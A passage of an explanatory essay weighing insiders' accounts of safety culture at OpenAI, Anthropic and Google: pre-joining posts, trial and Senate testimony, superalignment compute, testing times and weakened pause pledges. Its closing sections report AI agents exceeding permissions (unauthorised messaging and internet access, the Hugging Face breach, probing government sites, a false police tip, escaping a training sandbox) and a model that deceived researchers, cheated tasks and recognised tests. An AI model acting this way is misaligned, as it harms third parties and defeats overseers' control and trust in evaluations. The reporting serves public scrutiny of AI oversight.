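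Carlsmith's post shows that an employee's personal standard can be far stricter than the practice of the company they join. He published it partly so that nobody would take his joining Anthropic to mean he thought the company was safe enough. He wrote it before his first day, so it isn't an inside account of Anthropic's culture.

### What they expect the job to do to their judgement

*Reasons for and against* predicts that a job at a frontier company will change a person's views about safety, perhaps "slowly and sneakily". It says that most people's opinions drift towards those of the people they talk to every day, and that the typical employee might be less frightened of future systems than a newcomer who joins to work on safety. It treats this mostly as a drawback, but accepts that the employees might be right.

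The writer also worried that owning company shares could distort employees' judgement, especially if they help decide on releases. The writer thought this effect would be weaker at Google and Meta, whose staff could sell their shares on the open market, than at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose staff rarely could at the time.

Another danger is safetywashing, which means using safety research for publicity when it does little to make the company's models safer. A researcher might join a useful project and then move, one reasonable request at a time, to work that mainly makes the company look good. The writer doubted that people would always notice this as it happened.

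Carlsmith worried about becoming less willing to speak and about changing his mind. He had heard complaints that Anthropic's staff were prone to groupthink and too confident that the company would put safety ahead of commercial interests, and he planned to see for himself. But he refused to promise that his views would never move towards his colleagues', because he might learn something from them. This is sensible, but if he becomes less worried, he will find it hard to work out whether good arguments or pleasant colleagues persuaded him.

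The writers' predictions about themselves may be wrong. But neither had started work yet, which made it easier for them to admit that the job might lower their standards.

### Safeguards against a changed standard

Carlini agreed to spend a year at Anthropic and then reconsider. In March 2025 he did not expect AI to match people at everything within two or three years, but he wrote that if this looked possible a year later, he should probably rethink his decision completely. But experts disagree about such forecasts, so he could honestly reach either conclusion, and he would do so after a year among people building the technology.

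Carlsmith negotiated his freedom to write before he started. Anthropic would have to approve anything specifically about his work there, but he could write about other subjects, including AI, if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He would keep the communications staff informally updated. If he couldn't write as much as he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. He also planned to live so that he could comfortably quit or see his shares lose value, and to stay in touch with people who disagreed with his colleagues.

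The post itself may be his most useful safeguard. It is a dated record of his estimate of the danger, his opinion of Anthropic's plans and several disagreements with the company. If he writes a similar post in 2028, readers can compare the two. Most insiders have left no such record, so nobody can tell whether their views have changed.

A new employee could also ask friends outside the company to tell her if her standards seem to be slipping. They would probably notice if she stopped minding an eight-day test. But she might have seen confidential results showing that eight days was enough, which she couldn't share. Her friends would then have to decide whether she had learned something or just got used to the place.

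An employee can also write down in advance what would make her quit, but the wording matters. Suppose an Anthropic employee had promised herself in 2024 to leave if the company seriously violated its safety framework. Anthropic replaced the framework on 24 February 2026, according to GovAI, and dropped its pledge to pause. Replacing the framework didn't violate it, so she could stay without breaking her promise.

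If she had instead promised to leave when Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause, she would have had to resign or admit that she had changed her mind. Such a promise is a stronger safeguard, but it could also force her out over a change she thought was an improvement. Perhaps she should let herself stay in that case, but only after explaining her reasons to someone who had read the original promise.

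Lovkush, a blogger, suggested at a party that an Anthropic researcher who works on making models more capable should publish such conditions. The researcher replied that this would become a checkbox exercise, with people copying a standard statement that had no consequences. Lovkush then proposed that each employee publish a note every six months saying they had reflected on the risks and decided to stay or leave, and finally suggested a private conversation twice a year instead. The researcher disliked the first version of that idea, which sounded like an inquisition, but seemed to accept that a regular discussion would be useful. Lovkush says he remembers the conversation poorly, and he is guessing when he describes the researcher as struggling to avoid the question, but the objection to standard statements is still a good one.

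There is little public evidence of how well any of these safeguards work. The closest thing to a test concerns weapons rather than catastrophic accidents. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) writes that he resigned after Google signed a military contract without the limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance that he had fought for. He criticised Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, for staying despite having signed a pledge in 2018 never to support autonomous weapons. Dean later left to start a company. Turner then added a note saying that Dean's departure honoured the pledge, though Turner knew of no public evidence that Dean left because of the contract. It is therefore hard to tell whether the pledge had any effect, even though it was public and Dean is well known.

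### How the biases compare

Current employees have salaries, friends and often shares at stake, and they can't reveal confidential information. Some also show their employer drafts before publishing. Carlsmith showed his post to Anthropic's communications staff, although he wrote that he was speaking only for himself. The post about OpenAI's alignment blog advertised that blog, so its author had a reason to describe the research favorably. Employees who say nothing may be content, cautious or busy.

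People who leave on good terms are freer to speak, but many want references or might return, as French-Owen said he might, and some hold shares. The writer Gwern claimed that, as of 16 July 2025, the day after French-Owen published his reflections, OpenAI could still forbid former staff from ever selling shares they had already earned. If French-Owen owned OpenAI shares, he had some reason to be polite.

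People who leave and criticize their company have other incentives. Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* points out that a public resignation can excuse their past work or advertise a new venture. Jacob Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic because he had left before receiving any shares. This answers the suspicion that his warning was meant to promote the company's technology, but someone who has given up that much money also has a strong reason to believe it was necessary, just as someone who stays has a reason to believe that staying was right.

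People who leave quietly can still be critics. Futurism reports that Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, shared an internal message before he left OpenAI accusing the company of turning his team into a propaganda arm. If nobody had leaked the message, he might have seemed content with the company.

All these groups are subject to selection bias. People who found the job intolerable are less likely to have stayed, those who joined had already decided in the company's favour, and those who turned down an offer seldom publish their reasons. As the earlier example of 100 researchers showed, people who stay and people who leave can hold very different standards even if nobody has changed their mind.

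A statement is more informative when it goes against the speaker's likely bias. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless. If 90 per cent of employees at a careful company would say in public that their colleagues take risk seriously, and 75 per cent at a careless one would too, hearing it from one employee raises the chance that the company is careful only from 50 to about 55 per cent (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.75)). Now suppose a critic who has resigned admits that she never saw the company cut a test short. If 40 per cent of critics would admit this at a careful company and 10 per cent at a careless one, the chance rises from 50 to 80 per cent (0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1)).

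Coxon admitted, against his likely bias, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, although he had been there for only four months. Carlsmith's likely bias was in Anthropic's favor, but he wrote just before joining that it had no adequate plan for superintelligence. Evan Hubinger later said much the same while working there. French-Owen liked OpenAI and praised its staff, so his remark that the theoretical risks were "not the focus" is probably better evidence than his praise.

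## Testimony under oath

Several former OpenAI employees and directors have testified under oath, most of them in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company came to trial in Oakland, California. Witnesses in court have less choice about what to admit than Coxon and Carlsmith had, because the other side's lawyer can ask about whatever they left out, and lying under oath is a crime.

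### Musk v. Altman

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and put $38 million into it in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He sued in 2024, accusing Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft, one of its major investors, to pay $150 billion to OpenAI's charitable arm.

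Musk's main legal claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (Gulf News, *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire*, 2026). Neither claim required the jury to decide whether OpenAI's models were safe. Safety came up because OpenAI had made it part of its mission, so Musk's lawyers could present a skipped review or a disbanded safety team as a sign that the company had abandoned that mission.

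Each side's interests affected which insiders the jury heard. Musk's lawyers had no reason to call a safety researcher who thought the reviews worked well, and Musk also controlled xAI, a competitor that would have gained if OpenAI had lost. An employee whose experience helped neither side would probably not have been called to testify.

### Rosie Campbell

Rosie Campbell testified for Musk on 7 May. She had joined OpenAI in 2021 and by 2024 was on the AGI readiness team, which Miles Brundage left when he resigned. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that the team worried particularly about a few companies controlling most of the world's AI capability.

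"When I joined, it was very research-focused," she testified, and people often talked about AGI and safety. OpenAI became more like a product company over time, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Her testimony fits Calvin French-Owen's impression of a divide between veterans and newer staff. Hiring alone could have produced the change she described.

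In late 2024, Campbell learned that OpenAI was dissolving her team. The company also closed the superalignment team, its other group working on long-term risk, that year. Members of Campbell's team could look for other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left. About half of her team also left, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. A company can have good reasons for moving safety staff into other departments, where they may have more influence on products, but it loses much of their experience when half of them leave instead.

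Campbell was also uneasy about OpenAI's board, which had fired Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. Two independent directors then resigned, and she didn't think their replacements had the same kind of safety experience.

Campbell's most specific evidence concerned a launch in India. Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 there through its search engine, Bing, before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. This internal panel reviewed models before release. She said the model itself did not present a huge risk, but she objected because OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful" and to know that people were following its safety processes reliably.

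A skipped review might matter even when nothing goes wrong, as harmless cases did at NASA, because the next manager in a hurry can cite it as an example. But a single skipped review isn't yet drift, and it was Microsoft that skipped this one. The episode is therefore better evidence of OpenAI's weak control over a powerful partner than of how OpenAI's own staff treated the review.

#### Cross-examination

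Questioned by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell agreed that building AGI would probably take a great deal of money, but she said that creating a superintelligent model without the right safety measures would not fit the mission of the organisation she had joined. When they asked about computing power, she said that commercial products needed it but that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

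They also had her say that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. This went against the interest of Musk, whose side had called her. But she was comparing a company where she had worked for three years with one she presumably knew only from outside. OpenAI could also be more careful than xAI and still have fallen short of its own promises.

Campbell also told the jury why she had signed the 2023 staff letter calling for Altman's return. She feared that without him OpenAI's employees would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would be even less committed to safety. By her account, then, her signature was not a vote of confidence in Altman. Other signatories may have had financial reasons, since TechCrunch notes that the firing coincided with an offer to buy employees' shares. Campbell gave her explanation two and a half years later, as a witness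 for Altman's opponent, and people don't always remember their motives accurately. Still, it closely resembles the race argument she would have heard at work.

### Mira Murati, Tasha McCauley and the safety board

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, testified in a recorded deposition that the jury watched on 6 May. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said, "No." She had checked with Jason Kwon, who ran the legal department, and found that his account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she made sure that the safety board reviewed the model, Peters reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to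 Her* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, citing The New Yorker.

Murati's testimony is the strongest evidence about safety review to come out of the trial because she took part in the conversations she described and acted on them. By her account, Altman, the chief executive, gave her false information that could have let a model skip its safety review, but she checked it and the review went ahead. The process worked in this case, but it is fragile because it depended on one executive's suspicion. Her testimony does not establish whether Altman knew the information was false.

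Murati called her criticism "completely management related". She founded a rival company after leaving OpenAI, but in 2023 she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors to explain more fully why they were removing him. She feared OpenAI would collapse. Treating her as a witness against the company's whole approach to safety would be a mistake.

Tasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2018 to 2023, said in another recorded deposition that the directors "had real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. According to TechCrunch, he had not told them about the decision to launch ChatGPT to the public. They therefore could not ask beforehand whether the testing was adequate. Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had expressed "extreme concern" about not being told, though she works for one of Musk's companies and is the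 mother of four of his children.

McCauley also testified that the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people were "copying" Altman's dishonesty. If this was true, OpenAI's managers were learning from their boss in the way Schein described, but they were picking up a habit of misleading people rather than a view about risk. McCauley was a director and did not work alongside these managers, so her account was partly secondhand.

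News reports and lawyers have sometimes confused the two episodes. Business Insider reported that McCauley said Altman's false statement concerned the review of GPT-4 Turbo before its launch in India. But the Indian launch Campbell described was Microsoft's release of a version of GPT-4 through Bing. Either the reporter or McCauley may have mixed up the two.

According to The Mendocino Voice, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, and asked an expert witness how a non-profit's board should view that. If GPT-4 Turbo was the model in Murati's deposition, the jury had heard the day before that it did go through review. The expert, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who was charging Musk's side $1,500 an hour, answered that a board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Campbell had made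 much the same point about the Indian launch, but she was describing events at her own company, while Schizer was relying on facts Molo had supplied.

### OpenAI's answer and the verdict

OpenAI defended itself mainly by pointing to its need for money and to Musk's motives. Altman testified on 12 May that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. He said Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company's lawyers argued Musk had been content with a for-profit OpenAI when he expected to be in charge.

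One of them asked Schizer whether a lack of money kept OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission, given that the non-profit's stake in the business was worth about $200 billion. Schizer said the non-profit could have had more. OpenAI's expert on non-profits said that Schizer was repeatedly wrong about the deals behind that figure, according to Piedmont Exedra. A charity with $200 billion can pay for a lot of safety research, but Campbell and McCauley had doubted that the people responsible for oversight knew about launches in time to stop them.

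On cross-examination, Molo first asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman replied, "I believe so," and acknowledged having heard that people he had done business with called him a liar, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

The jury also heard from Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher who had stayed at OpenAI. He started there as an intern in 2017 and is now its "chief futurist", studying the effects of AI on society, the economy and security. According to the reporter Elizabeth Lopatto, he described the job as his best attempt to help OpenAI fulfil its mission. Achiam's career is evidence that someone who came to do safety research could spend more than eight years at the company and still believe in its purpose. That is compatible with Campbell's account of her team, since people can believe in a mission while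 disagreeing about how well their employer is pursuing it.

On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously rejected Musk's claims because he had sued after the three-year deadline. They did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its non-profit structure, Goldman (2026) notes in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. She said that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", Fortune (2026) reports. Musk announced an appeal, according to The Decoder (2026).

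The jurors therefore never had to decide whether they believed Campbell, Murati or Altman. OpenAI won the case, but the verdict is not evidence of whether the company's safety reviews were sound, and a win for Musk on the charity claims would not have been either.

### The Senate hearing

Twenty months before the trial, on 17 September 2024, a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee heard from four witnesses, two formerly at OpenAI, one at Google and one at Meta. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) shows Senator Richard Blumenthal administering the oath. The companies had no lawyers there to question the witnesses. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, did much of the questioning. They had already drafted a framework for regulating AI, which at least two of the witnesses praised. The witnesses could be punished for lying, but they were under little pressure to concede anything.

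#### William Saunders

William Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years, on the superalignment team and its predecessor, and resigned in February 2024. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he credits the company with pioneering some tests for dangerous capabilities, but says it "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". He feared the company would miss a dangerous ability in some future model. His statement doesn't give an example of a test the company rushed.

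He was much more specific about security, testifying that for long periods OpenAI had weaknesses that would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He was describing his own access, and the company's security records could confirm or refute his account. ChatGPT users would never notice such a failure, whereas outside testers can at least look for dangerous abilities in a released model.

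Like Jan Leike, Saunders said the superalignment team had struggled to get the resources it needed. The team was supposed to find ways to control systems that could manipulate their supervisors or hide misbehaviour, and it had to "figure it out as we went along", which he called terrifying when the harm could be catastrophic. He resigned because he "lost faith" that AI companies would make responsible decisions about AGI by themselves. This explanation describes a loss of trust in the companies and doesn't suggest that he ever came to accept more risk while he worked at one.

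#### Helen Toner

Helen Toner was a director of OpenAI from 2021 to 2023 but never an employee. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), she says that at some companies the launch date determines how much safety work staff can do, when the safety work should determine the launch date. She adds that her time on the board taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

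Blumenthal asked Toner what she had in mind. She described the Indian launch, which she said had reached tens of thousands of users without approval from the safety board that OpenAI had recently set up to coordinate safety with Microsoft. She also mentioned GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched the day before a Google event that might have overshadowed it. People inside the company had raised concerns that OpenAI couldn't fully carry out its safety commitments in time. Toner had left OpenAI's board by then, so she was repeating what others had said. She told the senators that her confidentiality obligations, which still applied under oath, limited what she could say even about her own time there.

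Hawley then read out Altman's statement to Congress that before releasing any new system, OpenAI tests it extensively, brings in outside experts, improves its behaviour and adds safeguards. He asked Toner whether this was accurate. She said that such a description could be accurate, but that the important questions were "how much is enough", who decided, and what incentives they had. A safety team might help to plan a product from the start, or might receive it a couple of weeks before the deadline with instructions to make it as good as possible. Altman's description would be true in either case.

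Toner said that this last example did not refer to a particular incident at OpenAI. She had also heard people at several companies ask for outside rules that would help them slow down. When Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, she said it depended entirely on how fast the company's research advanced. She had serious concerns if its most aggressive forecasts were right, and somewhat fewer if they were wrong.

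#### Meta and Google

David Evan Harris worked on the civic integrity and responsible AI teams at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, from 2018 to 2023. He said neither team still existed. He told the senators that two or more of the largest technology companies had a saying that compared regulators to a bear that chases the companies and eats the slowest. By that reasoning, a company needs only to stay ahead of one competitor, and any further spending on safety is wasted. OpenAI's lawyers used a similar comparison in Oakland when they asked Campbell about xAI.

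Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google in 2016 to work on AI ethics, found that incentives inside the company pushed developers to launch quickly. She and her colleagues responded by making part of their own work something that could be launched. They invented model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people, and these became common across the industry. Her testimony is an exception to the usual complaint about launch culture because she found a way to use that culture to her advantage, although this approach is easier to use for releasing a document than for delaying a product.

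### The brief by twelve former employees

In April 2025, a year before the trial, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file an amicus brief in Musk's case, a document in which outsiders offer a court information or arguments. Goldman (2025) reports in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* that the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the request for them. The group included Campbell, Saunders, Steven Adler, Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo.

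OpenAI was then planning to remove its non-profit's control over the business. The Star's *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025) reports that the former employees argued this would "fundamentally violate" OpenAI's mission, because the non-profit would no longer oversee the part of the organisation building AI. They also thought it would break the trust of employees and donors who had joined or supported OpenAI because of its commitments, according to NBC San Diego. One of the twelve, Todor Markov, called Altman a "person of low integrity". The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reports that he also described the company's charter as a "smokescreen".

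The twelve former employees could speak from experience about why they had joined. A recruit who turned down other offers because a non-profit was in charge has reason to object when the company proposes to change that. Their prediction about oversight is harder to assess. Keeping the non-profit in charge may have been necessary for good oversight, but it wasn't enough. McCauley's evidence suggests that the non-profit's board had trouble supervising OpenAI even when it had full control, because it relied on the chief executive to tell it what was happening.

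Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected the brief, finding that it made factual assertions and would not help her decide the legal questions at that stage. Campbell was the one who later testified to the jury in person and answered OpenAI's questions about her testimony.

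## What the companies did, compared with what insiders said

The jury in Oakland didn't rule on OpenAI's safety record, but outsiders can check some of the insiders' claims without a court. Four claims come up most often: that companies cut resources for safety work, shortened testing, weakened their promises under competition, and relied on trial and error that let serious failures through. Company documents, news reports and outside assessments are relevant to all four. These sources are only partly independent of the insiders, because journalists often got their information from anonymous staff.

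### The promised fifth

In July 2023 OpenAI announced that its superalignment team would get, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. In 2024 Jan Leike complained that his team had struggled to get computing power. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team never received anything close to the promised amount, citing half a dozen people familiar with its work. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and let researchers ask for more in between, but its leaders routinely refused the team's extra requests. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

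Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on how the 20 per cent is calculated, and one of Kahn's sources said that nobody had ever explained this to the team. The promise might have meant 20 per cent of the computing power every year, or 5 per cent a year for four years. Even 5 per cent would have been more than double the reported share. But it might also have meant 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years and the rest in the fourth, in which case OpenAI was still on schedule when it disbanded the team in May 2024, after ten months.

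Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage of computing power began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, voted to fire Sam Altman. Another said the team had been short from the start. If the shortage followed the vote, the team may have suffered mainly because Sutskever had lost influence. But OpenAI's leaders were giving the work a low priority even while they advertised it if the shortage came first.

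OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions, but it did say it had moved the team's researchers into its wider research organisation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw some merit in the change but thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Altman and Greg Brockman wanted to emphasise testing models under development over theories about controlling future ones. The evidence that this team lacked resources is strong, though nearly all of it comes from insiders. It doesn't show that OpenAI's safety work as a whole shrank.

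By August 2026 OpenAI was spending heavily on a different kind of safety work. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring a model for dangerous behaviour adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run it. The figure matches the old promise only by coincidence. The monitoring is meant to catch misbehaviour in today's models, whereas the superalignment team was preparing for future ones.

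### How long the tests took

Helen Toner told the Senate that people at OpenAI had doubted the company had time to carry out its safety commitments before launching GPT-4o. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous", suggested that describing the testing as reduced wasn't very fair, and pointed to the newly revised Preparedness Framework. But a framework shows only what a company plans to test, and the spokesperson, as Obsolete relates the reply, didn't say how many days OpenAI had spent testing any model.

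The company had also published less about some of its tests. It released GPT-4.1 that month without a safety report, saying the model was not a frontier model. Earlier in the year it had released Deep Research, a tool for searching the web, weeks before publishing a safety report in which it called the tool a frontier model. Google had not yet published a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which many people considered the most capable model on the market.

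Steven Adler was pleased with the revised framework overall, but he noticed that OpenAI had dropped a promise to test versions of its models that it had specially trained to do better in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. Such tests help show what a determined user might get out of a model, so a company that skips them may underestimate the danger. Readers can confirm this change by comparing the two versions of the framework, but they can't check the reported testing times that way.

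Fewer days of testing doesn't necessarily mean worse tests, because if the tester's team has automated the questions it used to type by hand, it might learn more in eight days than it once did in three weeks. Two reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, thought OpenAI's tests covered the broadest range of risks. But OpenAI told the institute that the company's own staff had been using the model widely for some time before outside testers finished their work.

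Even insiders may not know whether OpenAI kept its safety promises. One former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so fragmented that "I could never really tell what we had promised", or whether the company had done it. Reporting by the Financial Times supports the claim that testing times fell, and no published figures contradict it, but it is unclear whether the tests got worse. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing when each round of testing began and ended and what it covered.

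### Promises to pause

The insiders' claim that promises weaken under competition is easier to check, because the companies publish their frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to halt development and gave the race argument as its reason, The Straits Times reports. The Index's reviewers describe the replacement as a promise to consider pausing, on conditions that depend on what competitors do. One reviewer judged that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

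Another reviewer noted that OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. When OpenAI announced a further revision in August 2026, it said instead that the progress of its coming models called for a broader approach. It promised that the revised framework would cover training as well as release, so this revision may be stricter than the last.

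Google DeepMind has effectively cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, according to the Index. It has also extended the framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models inside the company, so counting the topics covered would give a misleading impression of improvement. Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause, but the Future of Life Institute points out that he and the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI set similar conditions. Several well-resourced companies, including some in China, would have to stop at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

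Such conditions can lower standards across an industry without anyone deciding to lower them. Suppose two companies each reserve the right to drop a safeguard if the other has dropped it. If one lapses, the other may drop the safeguard too, and then neither company's rule requires it to restore the safeguard. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned of this kind of collective weakening. They also found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification. Unless companies publish a list of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from an unjustified weakening.

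This is the best supported of the four claims, and Anthropic itself named competition as its reason. Barkett and colleagues would count a rule loosened because of rivals as a sign of drift. Anthropic could answer that it had learned something about safety, namely that a pledge to stop would let careless companies take the lead, but that answer depends on whether the race argument is sound.

### Agents acting without permission

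David Robinson warned that trial and error would keep producing failures, and bigger ones as models improved. The best-documented failure of 2026 is the breach of Hugging Face, for which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates:

- 12 May: During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents, although OpenAI has not allowed them to communicate.
- 26 May: An agent reaches the internet despite restrictions. An internal team notices both kinds of behaviour late that month.
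- 4 July: The agents' activity knocks out an internal service. Security staff repair it over the next few days, and tests resume.
- 10 to 12 July: Agents find login details for Hugging Face and break into its systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces the intrusion.
- 19 July: A security alert at OpenAI prompts an investigation, which connects the company's agents to the breach the next day.
- 21 July: OpenAI discloses its part in the breach.
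- 26 August: OpenAI publishes a full technical report. Two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, publish their own investigation.

OpenAI told the public within two days of the alert, but the alert came nearly eight weeks after the first unauthorised use of the internet. Hugging Face had announced the break-in three days before OpenAI noticed anything. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face. OpenAI said its own customers' data was not affected.

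Somebody at OpenAI saw the warning signs in May, but the leaders who handled the July repair didn't know how significant those signs were. This looks more like what Diane Vaughan called structural secrecy than the normalisation of deviance. The information hadn't reached the leaders in a form they could use, so they didn't knowingly accept the agents' behaviour.

More testing before release wouldn't have prevented the breach, because the model mainly responsible was for internal research only and its agents broke out during a test. They had weaker safeguards than OpenAI gives its public models. The insiders who complained about short tests were worried about dangerous models reaching customers, but this model did damage outside the company without being released.

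In early September, Fortune reported evidence that a different group of OpenAI's agents had carried out another takeover. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer on US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In one, agents found keys to Department of Education data, though they collected only public information. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, and posted it elsewhere online without being told to. Transluce, an outside evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into an Education Department site. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

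Anthropic had similar problems. In July it disclosed three break-ins by its models during safety tests, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the latest models from both companies had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a routine evaluation and had behaved in ways that may have been deceptive. Anthropic reported in October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one Claude model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the police objected that it took two months for anyone to detect and report it.

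These cases support Robinson's prediction that failures would recur. OpenAI's investigation also gives some support to his fear that they would grow, because it found that more capable models cheat on their tasks in more complex ways. But the reported damage was recoverable, so the cases don't show that trial and error has already become too dangerous to use. They also don't show that OpenAI and Anthropic have more failures than their rivals, because a company that monitors its agents closely and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither.

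OpenAI published its case for learning from use on 20 July, the day before it disclosed its part in the breach. It described giving limited access to a new model that could work on a task for a long time. Staff saw problems that earlier tests had missed, paused access, built new tests from what they had seen, and restored access with closer monitoring. The company argued that tests can never perfectly match real use, so it also needs careful, limited deployment. The method worked as it should for that model. In the Hugging Face case, staff also noticed the first problems, but tests continued.

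### Stopping a model, and stopping training

OpenAI has also stopped work when it considered the risk too high. After the breach, it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and postponed its largest planned run. It paused training again in September and said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the second pause came after an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September.

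Three days after announcing that pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). In October, Anthropic took the narrower step of suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

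The timing suggests that the companies were mostly reacting to failures. OpenAI partly denied this, telling reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). But in a post published that day, it named the breach as one of two developments that had made the work more urgent. The other was preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which would have required OpenAI to tighten its security even without the breach.

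Two failures at OpenAI in July, one private and one public, allow a rough comparison. After agents knocked out an internal service, OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing within days. After the Hugging Face failure became public, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks. Publicity may explain the difference, but the second failure was also much more serious, and the people who dealt with the first hadn't understood it. OpenAI had also paused access to the long-running model without any public scandal.

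OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence of a real standard, because the company stopped the model after its own tests, before customers could use it. But OpenAI was under intense scrutiny that week, and its standard had allowed the release of GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month, about six weeks after the company disclosed the breach. The publication Transformer called that release irresponsible and noted that GPT-6 Astra was remarkably good at recognising when it was being tested, which made its good results harder to trust. The UK institute had also found that the model wrote malicious code and tried to manipulate people in conditions like those of the summer's incidents.

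GPT-6.1 may have behaved worse than GPT-6, or OpenAI may have become stricter during September. To tell which, outsiders would need both models' scores on the same tests and the score OpenAI required at each date. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so shelving GPT-6.1 delayed its next flagship by only weeks.

Some of OpenAI's changes go beyond repairing the faults behind the breach. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment test that can block a model before staff start using it. It also expanded monitoring to cover all use of Astra with tools. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Thiokol's engineers had no comparable rule the night before the Challenger launch.

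Stopping also went against OpenAI's immediate commercial interest. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* cites The Verge's observation that a possible share offering and strong competitors would normally push a company to go faster. Yicai reports that OpenAI's operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and that investors were disappointed with its growth. But Yicai quotes online sceptics who suspected that "paused for safety" might become a respectable excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a pause was for safety or because of a failed run.

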